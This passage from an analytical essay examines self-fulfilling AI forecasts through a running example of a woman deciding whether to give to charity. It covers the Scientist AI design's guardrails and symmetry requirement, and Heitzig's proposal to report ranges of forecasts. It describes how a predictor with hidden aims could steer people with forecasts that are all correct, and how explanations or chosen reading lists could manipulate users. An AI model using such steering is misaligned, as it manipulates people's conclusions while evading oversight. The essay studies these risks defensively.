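Ana's payments to charity are an external measure, but her statement that she endorses giving is reflexive, perhaps more so than a report of anxiety. Other evidence might reveal a person's anxiety even if they describe it badly. If Ana is undecided, she may have no settled view to describe, and answering the question may help her form one. Deliberative polls seem to form some opinions in this way. In the 2022 forum that Goyal and colleagues studied, "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percent among people who deliberated and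 from 9.4 to 7.6 percent in the control group.

Researchers can still check some of the facts behind Ana's verdict, such as how much a tenth of her income is and whether a charity delivered the malaria nets it paid for. If a chatbot leaves her mistaken about these facts, researchers can show that without relying on her opinion of giving.

For the verdict itself, Kim would compare people who were exposed to the prediction with people who were not. In Ana's original example, a forecast of 0.4 is correct for people who hear it but too high for people who hear nothing, whose probability is 0.3. Kim expects such gaps to be larger when people are less sure of themselves and when few independent measures exist. If exposed and independent measures turn out to agree, Kim proposes narrowing the theory. Researchers have not yet tested this across different kinds of judgment.

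In the anxiety example, answers from people who never heard the prediction would be a better guide to how anxious people were to begin with. In Ana's case, though, both groups may be reporting their views correctly. Comparing them can show how much the prediction changed people's conclusions, but it can't show that 0.3 is the right figure for someone who has heard it.

The 2019 and 2021 polls have a clear advantage as a standard because they took place before chatbots like these were in wide use, so the models could not have influenced the participants. But those polls are ageing, and many participants in new ones will have used chatbots for years. If chatbots have already changed what people think about taxes, the first survey in a new poll will include that change, and participants may repeat the chatbots' arguments in the discussions. Organisers could keep AI-written text out of the briefing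 papers and compare participants who use chatbots with those who don't, although the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

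## Scientist AI and the choice among self-fulfilling answers

DeliberationBench measures how a finished chatbot influences people. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal aims to prevent one source of that influence during training. The predictor isn't rewarded for changing what people do, and separate code, which people can inspect, selects what to release. Such a predictor should have no incentive of its own to steer Ana towards giving or refusing. But if there are several forecasts, each of which would come true if she heard it, something still has to determine which one she hears.

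### The predictor and the release code

The predictor, Q, estimates the probability of one statement given others. Its developers fix a collection of records and a prior, a set of starting probabilities that favours simpler explanations of the world. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then implies an answer to every question, and the developers train Q to match those answers as closely as possible.

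Before training, software rewrites the records so that most of them report only that someone made a claim. For example, a website's statement that the Earth is flat becomes a record that the website made this claim, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), is a non-technical account of the design, which they are developing at the nonprofit LawZero. They write that if the internet filled up with flat-Earth claims, an ordinary model would learn to repeat them, while this predictor would learn more about the people who make them.

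In Ana's case, the rewriting separates "Ana said that she endorses giving" from "Ana endorses giving". Bengio and colleagues classify people's thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the predictor can only infer whether she endorses giving, even after the month is over.

The Scientist AI design forbids rewarding, ranking or selecting a version of the predictor during training because of any effect of its answers, whether observed, predicted or desired. But what people do after hearing a forecast can still enter the records used to train the next predictor. That predictor could then learn views that the last one helped to create, as a retrained Habermas Machine could. The design attaches a source, a place and a date to each claim, but these alone would not show what forecast the speaker had heard.

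A second model, the explainer, suggests further statements that might be relevant to a question, and Q estimates how likely each one is. The release code then outputs either a number or nothing. Its guardrail uses Q to estimate how much answering, rather than staying silent, would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase reaches a set limit, the code withholds the answer.

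### A predictor with no favourite outcome

Fixed records alone don't guarantee that a predictor will ignore its own influence, or be "consequence-blind", as *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls it. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a symmetry requirement. If two futures are equally likely given the same past, training must not favour a predictor that leads to one over an otherwise identical predictor that leads to the other.

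The paper's example is a number that starts at zero and moves one step up or down each turn. The forecast influences the direction, and any forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 for the chance of a step up becomes the actual chance. A predictor with a hidden aim could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a 3/4 chance of a step up whenever it was below 10, and a 1/4 chance whenever it was above. Every forecast would be correct. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down can't do this, because it would have to steer just as strongly towards −10. It could still hold the number near zero, because zero stays the same when up and down are swapped.

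The requirement applies to the training process because an imperfectly trained predictor will break the symmetry by accident. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to verify from a system's answers alone and protects only against steering between outcomes that really are interchangeable.

### The consistency condition

Before the code releases a forecast, it looks for a number that satisfies

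q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

- q is the number the code is considering.
- Q is the predictor, and Q(...) is the probability it gives.
- y is the statement to be forecast, here "Ana endorses giving at the end of the month".
- x is what the system knows about Ana, including her reading list, and the vertical bar means "given".
- do(released answer = q) means that the code sets the answer to q from outside, as an experimenter would. This can change what happens afterwards but not what happened before.

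The "do" means the predictor has to leave Ana's past as it was and estimate only what hearing 0.9 would change. Without it, the predictor might treat a released answer of 0.9 as evidence that Ana was generous all along, since something would have led the code to release so high a number.

The right-hand side is therefore the predictor's estimate of Ana's reaction function at q, so the condition is the earlier f(q) = q with the estimate replacing her true response. The 1954 theorems guarantee a solution if the estimated response is continuous. If there is no solution, the code may release the number with the smallest gap between the two sides. For the contrary Ana, who endorses giving if the forecast is below 0.5 and refuses otherwise, that number is 0.5, and the gap is also 0.5. She would certainly refuse after hearing it, so releasing no forecast seems better in her case.

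To learn these responses, the predictor has to estimate what would happen if it gave various answers, including ones the code will never release. Fornasiere and colleagues describe making such estimates accurate as an open problem. Heitzig points out that this is hard because only the released answer is ever followed by an outcome.

### Three consistent answers for Ana

With Ana's first reaction function, only 0.4 satisfies the consistency condition, so the code has no choice to make. With her second function, three answers satisfy it (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). Bengio and colleagues require the code to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as fit to the fixed records, the size of the gap in the consistency condition, and the predicted probability of harm. Fit to the records can't distinguish between the three answers here, since they all come from the same predictor. The table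 shows what some other rules would select, assuming that donations pay for malaria nets.

| Rule for choosing | Forecast selected for Ana |
|---|---|
| Smallest gap between forecast and result | 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 tie |
| Lowest expected squared error | 0.1 and 0.9 tie |
| Closest to even odds | 0.5 |
| Closest to her probability without a forecast, 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.5 tie |
| Fewest households short of money | 0.1 |
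| Fewest deaths from malaria | 0.9 |

The expected squared error is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, and any other score that treats the two outcomes alike will also have the same expected value for both answers. Ruling out 0.5 because its expected error is higher would be steering, even if the release code did this instead of the training process.

The symmetry requirement doesn't break the tie either. Swapping "endorse" and "refuse" leaves Ana's second reaction function unchanged and turns 0.1 into 0.9, but the rest of her situation isn't symmetrical. She would probably refuse if she heard nothing, and a pledge affects her bank balance and a charity's budget in ways that a refusal doesn't.

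Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing an answer without regard to its consequences, for instance by picking the one that "commits the least about the future". They don't define this phrase. If it means the answer closest to even odds, Ana hears 0.5, and 500 people in a thousand endorse giving, compared with 300 without a forecast. The choice doesn't depend on which outcome is better, but it still changes what 200 people conclude.

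Choosing by harm gives a definite answer once someone has specified the harm. The code releases 0.1 if the designers list household debt and 0.9 if they list preventable deaths. Either way, the designers have taken a position on the question that Ana set aside a month to consider, and their choice changes the answer that 800 people in a thousand will give.

Staying silent would leave the figure at 300. The guardrail might require silence instead of one answer but not the other. Announcing 0.9 multiplies the odds of endorsing giving by 21, from 3:7 to 9:1, while announcing 0.1 multiplies the odds of refusing by about 3.9. With a limit of ten, the guardrail would block 0.9 if the designers had counted pledges as the harm, but it would allow 0.1 even if they had counted refusals. The guardrail also treats silence as the cautious option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where silence carries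 its own risks need a separate analysis.

An explicit rule is an improvement on a preference hidden inside a trained model, because people can read it and object. But they have to look at the rule itself, since the forecasts would match the results just as well under a different rule. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* argues that we should be slower to regard a prediction as faultless when it has made itself true. Ana would also need to know about the rule, because she would learn much less from "0.1" than from "0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would all come true, and our rule selects 0.1".

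### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of probabilities so that it never has to choose among them. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and announcing 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that probability correct. If the system picks one, it makes a decision about her company, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

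A set needs its own test of consistency, and Heitzig's allows for what Ana might do with the answer. If she hears "0.1 to 0.3" and decides that 0.1 sounds most like her, the probability that results must also be in the set. The same must hold for every narrower answer she could take from the set, and each value in the set must be one that some such reading would bring about. A weaker test would require only that Ana's probability, after she hears the set, lies somewhere inside it. The range from 0 to 1 always passes that test, and so do 0.1 alone and 0.9 alone, which brings back the original choice.

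Many sets can pass, but one of them is contained in all the others. Heitzig calls it the least fixed point. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists, even if people don't respond continuously. The theorem requires only that a wider answer permits every reading that a narrower one does, which is true of any set.

The smallest answer can be built by starting with no probabilities and adding Ana's reactions one at a time. With her second reaction function, her probability is 0.3 if the system gives no answer, so 0.3 is added first. Hearing 0.3 would move her to 0.2, hearing 0.2 would move her to 0.15, and hearing 0.15 would move her to 0.125, so these are added in turn. If the answer must also be an unbroken range, it grows from 0.3 alone to 0.2–0.3, then 0.15–0.3, and approaches 0.1–0.3.

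Heitzig proves that this shortcut works under two assumptions. The response to a single forecast must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, which is true of both of Ana's functions. And a range must never provoke a response outside the responses to the individual numbers in it, which he calls the no-overshoot condition. The smallest range then runs

from a to p*

where a is the probability when the system gives no answer, and p* is the self-consistent forecast that repeated re-forecasting reaches from a. Heitzig also defines a wider, "even-handed" version, which is the smallest answer that contains a and every self-consistent forecast.

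| | First reaction function | Second reaction function |
|---|---|---|
| No answer, a | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Re-forecasting ends at p* | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Smallest range | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Even-handed range | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

### How the ranges would affect Ana

These ranges are correct, but hearing one still changes how likely Ana is to endorse giving. Under the no-overshoot condition, "0.1 to 0.3" leaves her with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, because those are the probabilities she would have after hearing each end alone. The range includes 0.3 only because that is the probability for people who hear nothing. Everyone who hears the range becomes less likely to endorse giving than if they had heard nothing.

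Heitzig accepts this, since his aim is only to stop the system from choosing the direction. But someone still has to choose between the smallest range and the even-handed one. Suppose Ana responds to the middle of the range she hears. The middle of the smallest range is 0.2, which leads to a probability of 0.15 that she endorses giving. The middle of the even-handed range is 0.5, which leads to a probability of 0.5. The choice of rule would then decide whether 150 or 500 out of a thousand people like her endorse giving.

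Heitzig calls this "a real modelling decision" and leaves open which version is better. Designers can at least make this decision before they know what anyone will ask. A rule adopted for every question is harder to skew towards one answer about charity than a definition of harm written with charity in mind.

The no-overshoot condition may also fail for real people. In a version of the startup example, Heitzig supposes that wide ranges unsettle the founder and pull the result back towards 0.4. Ana might react to vagueness differently. If hearing "0.1 to 0.3" made her dismiss the system and call her sister, and her probability rose to 0.6, the answer would have to include 0.6. It would then have to include 0.65, her response to hearing 0.6, and so on up to 0.9. One unexpected reaction would stretch the smallest range to at least 0.1 to 0.9. To find out how people react, experiments would have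 to give similar people ranges as well as single numbers.

Scientist AI's code releases one number, so a range doesn't fit the design directly. Heitzig offers his rule as a possible criterion for the step where the code has to choose. For Ana's second function, this would mean choosing 0.1, the only one of the three consistent forecasts inside the smallest range.

### Three meanings of "unbiased"

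Heitzig separates three properties that the word could refer to. A rule is agency-neutral if it leaves the system nothing to choose. It is value-symmetric if it favours neither high nor low probabilities. If Ana had asked how likely she was to refuse, the smallest range would be 0.7 to 0.9, which gives her the same information. A rule is even-handed if its answer includes every self-consistent forecast. The wider range has all three properties, while the smallest range lacks only even-handedness, because it omits 0.5 and 0.9.

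Heitzig says his safety argument needs only agency-neutrality. This seems right if the worry is a system with hidden goals, since it can't exploit a choice it doesn't have. But a neutral endpoint for Ana would also have to stay the same whatever she had read, and the smallest range starts from her probability when the system gives no answer, which depends partly on her reading. In the next table, her second reaction function stays fixed, and different reading lists change only what she would conclude without a forecast.

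| Probability without a forecast | Smallest range | Even-handed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.49 | 0.1 to 0.49 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 exactly | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Replacing a single article might raise the starting figure from 0.49 to 0.51, and the smallest range would then point towards giving instead of refusing. A system that chose the articles would regain the power that Heitzig's rule took away. In the last row, where Ana reads the accounts of lives saved, she would get one precise figure, because the reading had already brought her to a point where the forecast had no further effect.

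The even-handed range doesn't change in this example, which is a strong argument for it. But Ana learns little more from it than that she could go either way, and it would also change if her reading changed how she responds to forecasts.

### Explanations as a second route of influence

In the formal model of Scientist AI, the code releases either a number or nothing. Elsewhere in the paper, Bengio and colleagues write that the system can also return the explainer's statements, as a record of how it reached the number. If Ana reads them, they become part of her materials. The consistency condition accounts for the number's effect on her but has no term for the explanation.

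Suppose the code can attach either of two true explanations to a forecast for Ana, who has her first reaction function. One lists her monthly expenses and leaves her response as it was, at 0.2 + 0.5p. The other describes people in her position who were glad they gave, and adds 0.1 at every forecast. The consistent number is 0.4 with the first explanation and 0.6 with the second. A function that had only one consistent answer now has two, and the code can reach either by choosing the explanation first. A fuller condition would include both:

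q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q, released explanation = e))

This would make the number correct for its accompanying explanation, but it wouldn't determine which explanation to use. The rule about audited criteria covers every selection the code makes, including this one, so the designers would still have to write a criterion for choosing explanations. Low risk of serious harm wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't distinguish an explanation about her monthly expenses from one about other people's satisfaction.

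Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the part of the system that generates arguments doesn't have to be neutral, and may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving ones, as long as the neutral predictor can evaluate them. This works well when the predictor uses the arguments to estimate a probability, because it can give little weight to a bad one, but less well when a person reads them. The predictor can mark a false statement as improbable, but a one-sided selection of true statements would pass this check, as it would in Tarsney's example of the news channel.

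Removing the explanations would take away one way for auditors to discover a hidden goal and for Ana to check whether the forecast relied on a mistake about her income. One compromise would be to show the explanations to auditors straight away and to Ana only after she has given her answer. If she then found an error, she could start again.

### Contested moral claims

The system also applies the distinction between what people say and what is true to morality. If someone writes that torture is wrong, the data record that this person said so. Bengio and colleagues note that people can agree on that record whatever they think about the nature of moral truth. They treat "Red is the best color" the same way, as a sentence that looks like a factual claim but expresses a preference. They say that if moral questions have true answers, the predictor is not guaranteed to find them, and that their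 arguments for its accuracy cover only statements that are definitely true or false.

"Ana will say on the 30th that she endorses giving" is such a statement, but people dispute whether "Ana ought to give" is one. This restraint is sensible, because it keeps the predictor from presenting a common opinion as a moral fact. But Ana may still hear a forecast of 0.9 as advice, even though it is only a statement about what she will conclude.

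"Ana would endorse giving if she thought it through" falls in between. Bengio and colleagues write that adding context can often turn an unsuitable sentence into one that is true or false. Here the context would be the conditions under which Ana reflects, and someone still has to choose them.

The developers may not intend the system for questions like Ana's. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero expects it to monitor other AI systems and help researchers form hypotheses. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse all questions about how agents behave. They have in mind someone who tries to get a drug recipe by asking what an expert chemist would do, but the rule, read literally, would also block Ana's question about what she herself will conclude.

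### What the guarantees leave out

The central safety result in the paper by Bengio and colleagues is a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, and take the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be modest because no training signal points towards harm. Neither can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too small, but couldn't prove it right.

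In one of their examples, a guardrail screens messages from a mental-health chatbot that could gradually make healthy people ill. Suppose the harm requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous messages to each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors would miss any given message. If the misses were independent, the share of predictors that missed all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

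Ana's case shows that forecasts can influence people without containing errors. If the release code always chose the highest consistent forecast, it would announce 0.9 to everyone with her second reaction function, and 900 in a thousand of them would endorse giving instead of 300. Every forecast would match the predictor's honest estimate. This influence would remain however rarely errors line up, so the protection has to come from the criteria in the code and from whoever wrote them.

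The paper also sets aside honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. These mistakes matter for Ana because few records show how people respond to forecasts about their own values. The guarantee is relative to what the records support, so a predictor could underestimate its influence on her and still count as honest. The paper also excludes priors or datasets that someone designed to make the honest answer harmful, larger systems that act on the predictor's answers, and several predictors that affect one another.

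The guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse. A charity could ask the predictor what Ana would conclude after reading each of a hundred reading lists, get honest answers, and send her the list with the highest forecast. The predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions, so the release code would have to detect the pattern. It would also have to distinguish the charity from Ana, who might ask the same hundred questions to find the list that would most challenge her view.
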